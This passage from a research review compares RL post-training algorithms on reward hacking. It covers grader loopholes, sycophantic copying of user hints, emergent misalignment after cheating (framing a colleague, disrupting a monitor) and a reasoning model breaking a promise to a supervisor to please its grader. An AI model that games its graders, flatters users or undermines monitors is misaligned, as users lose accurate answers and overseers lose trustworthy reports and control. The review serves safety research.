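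But dilution would slow the learning of a rare and excellent answer just as much as it slows the learning of an exploit. GRPO also has a drawback when the flaw is small, because it gives a trivial preference as much weight as a large one, as in the earlier example of a reward model that slightly favours bullet points. GRPO handles large flaws best, so the ranking of algorithms in an experiment with a six-point bonus for cheating may not hold for a flaw worth a hundredth of a point.

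The KL penalties also differed. Both algorithms used a β of 0.04, but GRPO normalised its advantages, which RLOO normally doesn't do. The rewards in the first group above have a standard deviation of about 2, so normalising made GRPO's penalty about twice as strong relative to the reward. RLOO also subtracted its penalty from the reward, while GRPO put it in the loss. These differences probably had little effect on the outcome, because both penalties were small. If training raised the probability of the refusal from one in a thousand to one in two, RLOO's penalty would be about 0.25 points, compared with a bonus of six.

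The explanation for DAPO is harder to reconcile with the training settings. The appendix gives a single clip range of 0.2 instead of separate upper and lower limits, and otherwise lists GRPO's settings, including the KL penalty that DAPO normally omits. The main remaining difference would be that DAPO averages over all tokens, which gives short responses less weight. If a ten-token refusal appears with seven 100-token answers, GRPO gives the refusal an eighth of the group's total weight and DAPO about 1.4%. That should have slowed the spread of the refusal, yet the smallest model hacked more under DAPO than under GRPO. Without information about repeat runs, chance is a reasonable alternative explanation.

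### Comparing policies at an equal distance

A fairer test plots each policy's true quality against its KL divergence from the reference model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this kind of comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Having humans judge every checkpoint would be expensive, so researchers often use a "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels the data used to train a proxy reward model, the policy trains only on the proxy, and the gold model then scores the policy's outputs.

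Suppose RLOO ends at a divergence of 20 with a gold score of 60, and GRPO ends at a divergence of 10 with a gold score of 70. GRPO looks safer at these endpoints, and training it further, to a divergence of 20, would show why. If its gold score also falls to 60, the algorithms differ only in how far they moved the model. If it stays at 70, GRPO changed the model in a better way.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison, but varied the KL penalty rather than the algorithm. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. Some runs penalised divergence from the original model throughout training, with various penalty strengths (β). Others used *reference resets*, periodically replacing the reference model with a copy of the current policy.

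In theory, resets should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. The ideal policy after one round is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. This policy then becomes the new reference, so the ideal policy after the next round is

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big)\,e^{r/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

After $i$ rounds, the target is the same as for a single run with a penalty of β/i. But in the experiment, lowering β did not raise gold scores as high as resets did. The gold model scored the trained model's summary above a human-written one 78% of the time with resets and 62% with the ordinary penalty. Resets improved Qwen2.5-0.5B by a similar amount but did not improve Qwen2.5-1.5B.

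This is good evidence that the path of training can change how much a policy exploits a flawed reward, even when the theoretical target is the same. But Ackermann and colleagues used the same underlying algorithm in both conditions, a form of Dr. GRPO with one update per batch, so their result does not show that RLOO, PPO or GRPO differ in this way.

Divergence from the reference model helps make comparisons fair, but it doesn't measure hacking. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same tasks, one with a loophole available and one without. Divergence rose in much the same way in both, so it couldn't be used to tell which model was cheating.

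### Hacking under both RLOO and GRPO

Wang and colleagues used RLOO for most of their experiments on mathematics and programming. Some prompts leaked the answer, and some checkers accepted wrong answers that had an irrelevant feature. Models learned to exploit both loopholes, often while writing reasoning that looked honest. To detect this, the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. A model that depended on the loophole could often earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning.

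When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, hacking emerged again with the same warning signs, so neither algorithm prevents hacking. The test can't show which algorithm leads to more hacking, because the researchers trained each model until it earned more reward with the loophole than a model trained without the loophole.

In another experiment, they made the leaked answers harder to use by requiring the model to do up to three steps of arithmetic to recover them. The extra steps delayed the hacking considerably, but every version eventually earned nearly full reward. A slower start may therefore not be reassuring, because if GRPO's normalisation only delays an exploit, a longer training run could remove the benefit.

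### When the same mistake works everywhere

Whether training spreads an exploit also depends on how many prompts the exploit works on. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, in others groups of problems shared one, and in the most extreme case all 64 shared the same one. The checker had the same number of errors in every run.

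A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns on one affects the others. Let $V$ be the policy's pass rate, which is also its baseline, and let $u$ be the share of problems on which the checker accepts a particular wrong answer. Where the checker accepts it, the answer has an advantage of $1-V$. Where the checker rejects it, its advantage is $-V$. If the model is equally likely to give the answer on every problem, and learning transfers equally between problems, the average push is

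$$u(1-V)+(1-u)(-V)=u-V$$

A wrong answer that the reward accepts on 30% of problems becomes more common while the pass rate is below 30%, and less common once it rises above that. A wrong answer that the reward accepts on every problem becomes more common until the pass rate reaches 100%. If every problem has the same pass rate, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of these updates but not their direction, so GRPO should reinforce the same wrong answers as RLOO.

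The experiments broadly support this. Li, Pandey and Chen measured the share of rewarded answers that were wrong, averaged over problems. This share was about 13% before training, and the table shows how it changed under several training methods. The exact policy gradient averages over every possible answer instead of sampling, so it is the noise-free version of RLOO and Dr. GRPO.

| Training method | Wrong answer works on one problem | Wrong answer works on all 64 |
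|---|---|---|
| Exact policy gradient, Adam, smaller steps | −10 points | +3 points |
| Exact policy gradient, Adam, steps three times as large | −10 points | +60 points |
| GRPO, eight responses per problem | −10 points | +66 points |
| Exact policy gradient, plain gradient steps | about −8 points | about +87 points |

All the methods made isolated exploits rarer. Results for the shared exploit differed greatly between methods, but they also differed greatly when the same method used different step sizes. Tripling the step size changed the increase in the shared exploit from 3 to 60 points. A researcher who compared GRPO with only one of the two Adam rows could conclude that GRPO hacks far more or about the same amount, depending on the row.

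This is a problem for Yao and colleagues' comparison, which used the same learning rate for all three algorithms. The stock refusal in their experiment also worked on every question, so any of these algorithms would be expected to spread the exploit.

Repeat runs of the experiment also varied widely. With the smaller step size and the fully shared exploit, ten runs that differed only in their random seed ended with between 2% and 56% of rewarded answers wrong. The gap between GRPO and RLOO in Yao and colleagues' study is well within that range. The experiment's model, with about 100,000 parameters, may be less predictable than a large one, but the result is a good reason to run each algorithm several times before ranking them.

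Li, Pandey and Chen tested whether shared parameters caused the pattern by giving each problem its own copy of the model. The outcome then no longer depended on how many problems shared the wrong answer. The study's realism was limited, though, because each answer had only two digits and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in the model before reinforcement learning began.

### Several rewards at once

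Developers often add rewards together, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers. Each may be reasonable on its own, but their sum can reward bad behaviour.

Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer, and it solves a problem 70% of the time when it reasons at length. Reasoning at length earns 0.7 points on average. A quick guess earns one point for being short, even if it is never right. Guessing therefore scores higher, and any algorithm that maximises the total reward will tend towards it.

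*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO converges to the easier reward in a simple model of this situation, even if the policy starts out favouring the harder one. The proof covers GRPO's average update, without sampling noise. In the paper's calculations, Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient also converged to the easier reward.

They then tested three algorithms on language models. The only one not yet described here, MO-GRPO, normalises the two rewards separately before adding them, so neither dominates just because its scale is larger. The table shows the share of held-out problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in four attempts.

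| Training | Maths, bonus for short answers | Maths, bonus for an irrelevant feature of the answer | Programming, bonus for fast programs | Programming, bonus for near-instant programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 63% | 63% | 59% | 59% |
| GRPO, both rewards | 22% | 4% | 35% | 11% |
| Dr. GRPO, both rewards | 21% | 4% | 39% | 8% |
| MO-GRPO, both rewards | 22% | 2% | 37% | 12% |
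| GRPO, bonus only for correct answers | 58% | 63% | 60% | 59% |

The three algorithms failed by similar amounts in every column. With the bonus for short answers, all three produced bare guesses about nine tokens long. The last row shows a change to the reward instead of the algorithm. A correct answer earns 1 if it qualifies for the bonus and 0.5 if it doesn't, and a wrong answer earns nothing. This change removed nearly all the damage and still shortened the mathematical solutions by 44% compared with training on correctness alone.

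These results suggest that the algorithm matters little when the exploit is the highest-scoring policy. But normalisation could matter when the exploit earns only a small reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 0.9 and an easy shortcut earns 0.1. Trying to solve the problem earns more on average if it succeeds more than one time in nine. In a group of eight, Dr. GRPO gives a lone correct answer an advantage of about 0.79, and a lone shortcut in a group with no correct answers an advantage of about 0.09. GRPO's normalisation gives both an advantage of about 2.65, so on hard problems, where correct answers are rare, GRPO reinforces the shortcut as strongly as a solution.

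When Li, Woo and colleagues tried these weights with GRPO, Qwen3-4B avoided the irrelevant feature and kept its accuracy, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to include it in nearly every answer. With the bonus for short answers, accuracy fell sharply in both models. In a further test on the smaller model, lowering the weight of the irrelevant bonus delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Their main comparison used Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so it doesn't show whether removing normalisation would have helped. A simple run of Dr. GRPO with the small weight would test this.

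### Restraining the policy

Changing the KL penalty has reduced reward hacking by far more than the difference in hacking between GRPO and RLOO. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a flaw that let a program earn the maximum reward without solving the problem. They compared ordinary GRPO with several ways of restraining it. The figures come from tests with a system prompt that told the model it was an expert programmer, and the ± values are standard deviations. The models trained with GRPO also had this prompt during training, except the one in the last row, whose training prompt permitted the exploit instead.

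| Training | Hacking rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38.0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 49.8% ± 7.8 | 45.4% ± 6.3 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 40.7% ± 1.8 |
| GRPO with a persona penalty | 0.2% ± 0.4 | 44.2% ± 3.8 |
| GRPO with a prompt that permits the exploit during training | 42.7% ± 10.4 | 39.1% ± 3.7 |

The ordinary penalty applies to the training prompts. The persona penalty compares the policy with the original model on the same problems without the programmer prompt. It is meant to preserve the model's default character while letting the model improve in its programmer role. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the persona penalty also discourages the exploit in training, so the model seldom tries it and reinforcement learning has few chances to strengthen it.

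Both penalties almost eliminated hacking. The persona penalty seems to have preserved more of the improvement in programming, but the 3.5-point difference is no larger than the variation between runs. The persona penalty also kept hacking low under other system prompts. The model trained without a penalty hacked 53.6% of the time even when the system prompt told it not to, so it had learned more than a response to one instruction.

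It is surprising that the ordinary penalty worked with a weight of only 0.05. Li, Pandey and Chen point out that, under the usual target, two responses with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem 30% of the time and exploits the grader once in 10,000 attempts, correct solutions should remain 3,000 times as common as exploits. This could limit exploits on problems the model can already solve. On a problem it can't solve, though, the exploit earns three points more than an honest failure. With β at 0.05, the usual target multiplies the exploit's odds relative to that failure by $e^{60}$, and GRPO's target also favours the exploit heavily. The penalty therefore probably worked by keeping the exploit from becoming established during the 200 updates, and the model might have found it in a longer run.

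In Yao and colleagues' experiment, a penalty of about the same size did not stop the model from hacking the reward. The rewarded response was a refusal, which the model already had reason to give to some questions, and no honest answer could score as high. The value of β alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a policy will exploit a flawed reward.

A strong KL penalty can even preserve hacking. In the multiplication experiment, training without a penalty made isolated exploits rarer. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 kept them at their original frequency and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%, because the penalty kept the model close to its original mixture of right and wrong answers.

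*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that penalises changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, without penalising changes in its responses. This is meant to keep the model's understanding of the task from shifting. Across three tasks, the method kept reward hacking below 3%, compared with as much as 100% under standard training.

Ackermann and colleagues dropped the comparison with a reference model altogether. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response would lose most of the score. If two nearly equivalent answers get very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong. They therefore penalise the size of the gradient:

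$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\big\|^2$$

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. Where the gradient is small, a slight change in the parameters barely changes the average reward, so the penalty steers training towards flatter regions. The program estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient a second time after a tiny step.

In a test on grade-school mathematics, a small language model judged the answers. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved 37.5% of the test problems before training. Its accuracy fell to 1.9% after training with no penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty also helped when a rule checked the answers, although the gains were smaller.

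Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can fail when a reward is wrong over a broad, flat region. The stock refusal is probably an example. Once a policy gives that refusal to every question, all its responses earn the same reward and the gradient is close to zero, so the penalty would not push the policy to change.

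## Does the algorithm affect sycophancy and other traits that nobody meant to reward?

The algorithm can affect these traits in principle, but the large effects measured so far come from changes in the data or the reward. A trait that has no direct effect on the reward will still spread if it tends to appear in high-scoring responses, and the data and reward largely determine which traits appear there. The algorithm determines how much each prompt counts, which changes how fast a trait spreads and occasionally whether it spreads at all.

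### The Price equation

Animal breeders know that selecting for one trait can change others. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, spotted coats and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a similar process in language models, using an equation that George Price published in 1970 for natural selection.

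Let $z(x,y)$ measure how much of some trait a response $y$ to prompt $x$ shows, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level, $T$, is the average of $z$ over prompts and the policy's responses. An update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor

$$\omega(x,y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

The new average of the trait is therefore the old average with each response weighted by ω. Taking all averages under the old policy,

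$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega z]-\mathbb{E}[z]=\mathbb{E}[\omega z]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[z]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,z)$$

The middle step works because the new probabilities sum to one, so the average of ω is one. For any algorithm, the trait's level changes by exactly the covariance between the trait and ω.

Suppose a maths tutor opens 40% of its answers with a compliment. Of those answers, 70% are correct, compared with 50% of the others, so 58% are correct overall. If an update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1, it must multiply that of every wrong answer by about 0.86 so that the probabilities still sum to one. Compliments then rise from 40% to 41.1% of answers, even though only the mathematics was scored. If updates continued in the same way until every answer was correct, compliments would level off at 48%, because they would no longer be associated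 with correctness.

Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a simulation of GRPO with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, where they could calculate everything exactly. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with quality and rarer if they correlated negatively, even though the reward did not include them.

For a trait inside the network, such as the strength of an internal signal, the equation needs a second term, because training can change how strongly the same response produces the signal. Soubki and colleagues removed this term by training only the layers above the one they measured. They followed 15 features, which are patterns of activity identified by a separate tool, while a two-billion-parameter model learned grade-school mathematics. Features generally grew stronger if they were associated with correct answers at the start, and weaker if they were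 associated with wrong ones. Most of this change happened in the first five updates, though accuracy kept improving afterwards. The covariance and the measured change at each update had a correlation of 0.98.

That match confirms that the sampling works, but the equation can explain a change only after it has happened, because calculating ω requires the policy's probabilities after the update.

### Where the algorithm enters

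Forecasting a trait requires an assumption about ω. The simplest assumption is that an update multiplies each response's probability by $1+\kappa\bar A$, where $\bar A$ is the response's average advantage and κ is a small constant. The change in the trait is then $\kappa\operatorname{Cov}(\bar A,z)$.

On a single prompt with rewards of 0 or 1, RLOO and GRPO both give correct answers a higher advantage than wrong ones, so they move any trait in the same direction, though at different speeds. With several prompts, they can move a trait in opposite directions.

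A model might be given equal numbers of ordinary and very hard questions, each with a method that the user suggests. Using that method would hurt slightly on the ordinary questions and help on the very hard ones.

| | Ordinary questions | Very hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 2% |
| Correct answers that follow the user's method | 46% | 70% |
| Wrong answers that follow it | 54% | 20% |

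The next table gives the change in how often the model follows the user, in units of κ.

| Algorithm | Ordinary questions | Very hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | −0.020 | +0.010 | −0.005 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | −0.037 | +0.025 | −0.006 |
| GRPO, groups of 64 | −0.040 | +0.057 | +0.009 |

RLOO makes the model less deferential on average, while GRPO with groups of 64 makes it more so. GRPO with groups of eight also makes the model less deferential, because small groups give the hard questions less extra weight. PPO with an accurate critic would do the same, since it doesn't rescale each prompt separately. So normalisation can reverse whether training strengthens or weakens a trait, but only if the trait raises reward on some prompts and lowers it on others, and the two effects roughly balance.

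This calculation treats the responses to each prompt as independent of everything else the network does, which is never quite true. There is some evidence that the assumption is still useful. If the "trait" is the reward itself, GRPO's advantage gives

$$\Delta R=\kappa\operatorname{Cov}\!\Big(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma},\,r\Big)=\kappa\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma}=\kappa\sigma$$

where σ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Without normalisation, the result would be $\kappa\sigma^2$. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the first formula. Its developers fitted the constant on one training run and then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. They also predicted how far a behaviour would spread from how common it was before reinforcement learning and its average advantage, and changes to the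 reward suppressed misbehaviour about as much as the formula said they would. Since these predictions concern GRPO, they don't test whether an unnormalised algorithm would follow the $\sigma^2$ version.

Clipping and the KL penalty also change ω, regardless of whether a trait is good. Clipping slows the spread of traits that depend on rare tokens, and the KL penalty lowers the advantage of responses that have become more common than they were in the reference model.

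### Copying the user's answer

Soubki and colleagues also tested the equation on a simple kind of sycophancy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control condition, each question came with a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, whether or not it agreed with the user. Each run had 100 updates, each on 16 new questions with eight responses per question, with three random seeds per condition.

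They then tested all the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Each question appeared in two versions with different wrong hints, and they measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong option when the user suggested it. A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, and 1 means the model always copied it.

Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect at the end of training on models whose training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or on models trained without hints. The Price equation's estimate of the change, averaged over seeds, was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

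The covariance explains why the dividing line falls where it does. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability $a$, spreads its mistakes evenly and ignores a hint that is right with probability $q$. The covariance between agreeing with the hint and earning the reward is then

$$a(1-a)\,\frac{4q-1}{3}$$

This is positive whenever the hint is right more than 25% of the time, the accuracy of a random guess. It is zero at 25% and negative at 10%. The model's skill at arithmetic doesn't affect the sign, but it does affect the size, since a model that already gets nearly everything right has little to gain from copying.

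"Sycophancy" may be a strong word for this. The model seems to have learned to trust hints that deserved some trust in training, much as a student who can't do a sum would be sensible to copy a classmate who is right three-quarters of the time. Nothing in the test questions showed that the hints had become unreliable. But a developer who saw only the training reward would not have known that the model had stopped checking the user's claims.

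The experiment used one algorithm, a form of GRPO with normalised advantages but no clipping, KL penalty or division by length. Changing only the accuracy of the hints moved the measure from about zero to nearly one. RLOO and PPO would start with a covariance of the same sign, so they would probably produce the same habit. An ordinary KL penalty probably wouldn't prevent it either. Moving from random guessing to copying every hint adds a penalty of at most $\beta\log 4$, or 0.055 points when β is 0.04, but raises the average reward by 0.25 points if the hints are right half the time.

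The algorithm may affect the result by changing whether the model learns arithmetic or copying first. Because of the factor $a(1-a)$, the incentive to copy weakens as arithmetic improves, so an algorithm that sped up arithmetic relative to copying might produce a model that copies less. The original experiment needed only 18 short runs of a tiny model, so repeating it with RLOO and PPO would take little compute.

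### Flattery in preference data

Reward models for chat assistants learn from human judgements, and people often prefer to be agreed with. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues (2023) and Shapira and colleagues (2026) for the finding that human preference data favour agreeable responses over accurate ones that challenge the rater. If so, flattery is rewarded directly, and any algorithm that raises the reward will tend to produce more of it. A KL penalty restrains flattery only by restraining all changes to the policy, since, as Mohsin and colleagues note, it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

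The algorithm could still affect how much flattery a given bias produces. If responses are otherwise equally good, GRPO's normalisation should exaggerate a slight preference for compliments, as it did the preference for bullet points in the earlier example. This prediction is based on the formula, not on an experiment with flattery.

If the reward causes the problem, changing it should help, and Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait. Mohsin and colleagues tried a more elaborate version with GRPO. They built 800 sets of prompts about mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion. Each set had one question and two passages of evidence supporting opposite answers. A user then claimed authority, at one of three levels of insistence, and always asserted the same answer. The prompts were hardest for a sycophantic model when the evidence contradicted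 the user.

The reward had five parts. It favoured answers that stayed close to what the model had said without pressure, followed the passage, and agreed with the passage when the user disagreed with it. It penalised hedging and echoing the user, and on mathematics and physics it added a term for factual correctness. The scores came from a separate model that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another.

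On factual questions, the shift in answers under increasing pressure fell by 31–36% in four of the models and by 9% in Qwen3. On opinion questions, it fell by 38–41% in the same four. The same model supplied both these scores and the training reward, so a policy could have improved partly by learning that model's quirks. SycophancyEval, an existing test with forms of pressure that the training didn't include, provides better evidence. On that test, the tendency to adopt a wrong answer that the user had mentioned fell by up to 17 percentage points.

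Some of the improvement may have come from fine-tuning done before reinforcement learning. Mohsin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on answers it had given without any pressure, and they measured the starting scores before that stage. The reinforcement learning also needed an unusually strong KL penalty (β = 0.2), because the policy collapsed with weaker ones. Without a minimum length, the policy gave short, noncommittal answers that all scored alike, which left GRPO with no differences to learn from.

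Soubki et al. and Mohsin et al. showed that sycophancy can rise or fall a lot under one algorithm when the data or reward changes. Neither study varied the algorithm, so their results don't show whether PPO, RLOO or GRPO would make a model more sycophantic.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment would be a more serious side effect. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found that models that learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tried to reproduce this with open models and the DAPO algorithm.

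The researchers trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems, using a grader with three loopholes. One loophole let a program stop early and report success. Passing the tests earned up to four points, and using the right format earned one. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In others, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the researchers had first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described them.

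With descriptions in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most of the KL settings (0, 0.005 and 0.02). With the documents and no KL penalty, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. Golechha and colleagues then measured misbehaviour with six tests. The table gives the average over all six and the results of the two that contributed most. For the runs with descriptions in the prompt, it lists only the most misaligned models.

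| Model | Source of the loopholes | β | Average misalignment | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 0 | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 0.02 | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 0 | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 0 | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | documents | 0 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | documents | 0 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
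| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | documents | 0 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | documents | 0 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The models cheated consistently, but their misalignment varied. Two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in their random seed framed a colleague 65% and 39% of the time. In the runs with descriptions in the prompt, raising β from 0 to 0.02 barely changed the same model's average misalignment score. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned in a control run with the loopholes closed, so it isn't clear how much of its score came from cheating. In another set of runs, which accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned than before.

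The KL penalty may have had a subtler effect. Of two models that cheated at similar rates, the one trained with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.02 more often reasoned as though it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. Golechha and colleagues suspect that cheating spreads less to other behaviour when it never appears in the reasoning, but this is tentative because they haven't repeated the comparison with more seeds.

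The two studies also differed in their models, coding tasks and earlier training, so comparing them can't show whether DAPO causes less emergent misalignment than the algorithm Anthropic used. Golechha and colleagues did not know the details of Anthropic's training, and they replaced the original graders with a stricter one that counted only clear cases, such as evil intent or deliberate harm. In two of their models, the documents alone increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning began, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues reported no such increase. Any of these differences could explain why Golechha and colleagues found less misalignment. To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers would need to run two algorithms on the same model with the same loopholes.

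Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B to imitate insecure code, its average misalignment rose by about four points, not much less than the scores of the models that learned to cheat. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers can also cause emergent misalignment. Since imitation and reinforcement learning use quite different updates, the common cause is more likely to be the behaviour being trained than the update rule.

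Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as one mechanism for emergent misalignment. Responses that cheat may also tend to show other bad traits, and training may then strengthen them all together. But a model that learns to cheat at programming never frames a colleague during training, so that behaviour can't have occurred alongside high reward. The Price equation still holds on the new prompts, but there ω depends on how the network's shared parameters affect responses that were never scored, so advantages alone can't predict it under any algorithm.

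### Sixty runs, sixty characters

The difference between Olmo's two seeds is small compared with what Zhong (2026) found in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. The model rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9, and Zhong used that rating as the reward.

Zhong ran this experiment 60 times, using 30 seeds for each of two wordings of the rating question. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced different personas. Some models described human-like feelings, some sounded like Party loyalists, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. Some learned to say that their answer deserved full marks. The model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 before training, but the trained models claimed various identities, including Llama-3 and the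 Guardian Angel of China.

This set-up exaggerates the role of chance. If a model happens to rate a cheerful answer highly early on, it becomes more cheerful and may then rate cheerfulness even more highly. A fixed reward has no such loop, so the runs would probably turn out more alike. Even so, comparing the characters that two algorithms produce would require several runs of each.

### Pleasing the grader

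All the traits so far are patterns of behaviour. Reward-seeking is closer to an aim, since a reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and acts on it. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 by changing what the model believed about its grader, and found that it sided with the grader more as training went on.

They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos, news articles and textbooks. The documents for one copy said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The documents for the second copy swapped the preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy leaned towards the style it believed the grader liked, the model was treating the grader as an authority. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

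The method had to set two parties against each other because, in early tests, a model that had learned only one party's preference tended to attribute it to the others too. To check the final method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to a conflict between honesty and success, in which a model can complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often two checkpoints of o3, both without safety training, broke the promise.

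| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested only the first case would have seen honesty improve.

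In the tests of coding style, Højmark and colleagues also set users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another, with no grader involved. The differences in their influence changed comparatively little during training, and it was mainly the grader's influence that grew. This suggests that the late checkpoint wasn't simply better at absorbing the documents. However, the trend varied between tasks, and in some of them the models seldom recalled the beliefs the documents were supposed to give them.

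There is also some evidence from a model's internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented more hackable and less hackable training environments differently, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This result is closer to the third meaning of "values" than a count of bad answers is, because it shows that the representation of the grader helped produce the behaviour.

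A model that tries to please its grader may still misjudge which behaviour the grader rewards. OpenAI describes a model that could correctly recognise an alignment test, in which it was supposed to refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded following every instruction.

Højmark and colleagues compared different amounts of training, not different algorithms. The failed replication on Olmo 3 by vigji doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect either, because Olmo differs from o3 in far more than its algorithm. But one result from Højmark and colleagues suggests that the algorithm could matter indirectly. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its graders shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. An algorithm that made cheating more common might therefore also make reward-seeking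 more common, even if it had no direct effect on aims. To test this, researchers would need to train models with different algorithms on the same flawed reward, then measure reward-seeking in each.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers usually respond to a bad habit by training on more kinds of task, so that a habit that works in only one place stops earning reward. This could make reward-seeking worse. In a framework published in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, Apollo Research predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

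Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates. If they are spread evenly over ten environments, a habit that works in only one environment benefits from 1,000 updates. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, it benefits from only ten. Working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward in every environment, so it benefits from all 10,000 updates in both cases. It may therefore become more common than any of the narrower habits, even if it starts out far rarer.

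*Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy model. Enough variety in training made reward-seeking dominate, however rare it was at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability required about the same proportional increase in variety. Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment showed a related pattern in a real but tiny network, where widely accepted wrong answers spread and isolated ones died out.

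Højmark and colleagues point out that varied training also can't easily correct the problem afterwards. Wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a competent reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend get the same advantages, so an algorithm that learns only from advantages can't favour one over the other.

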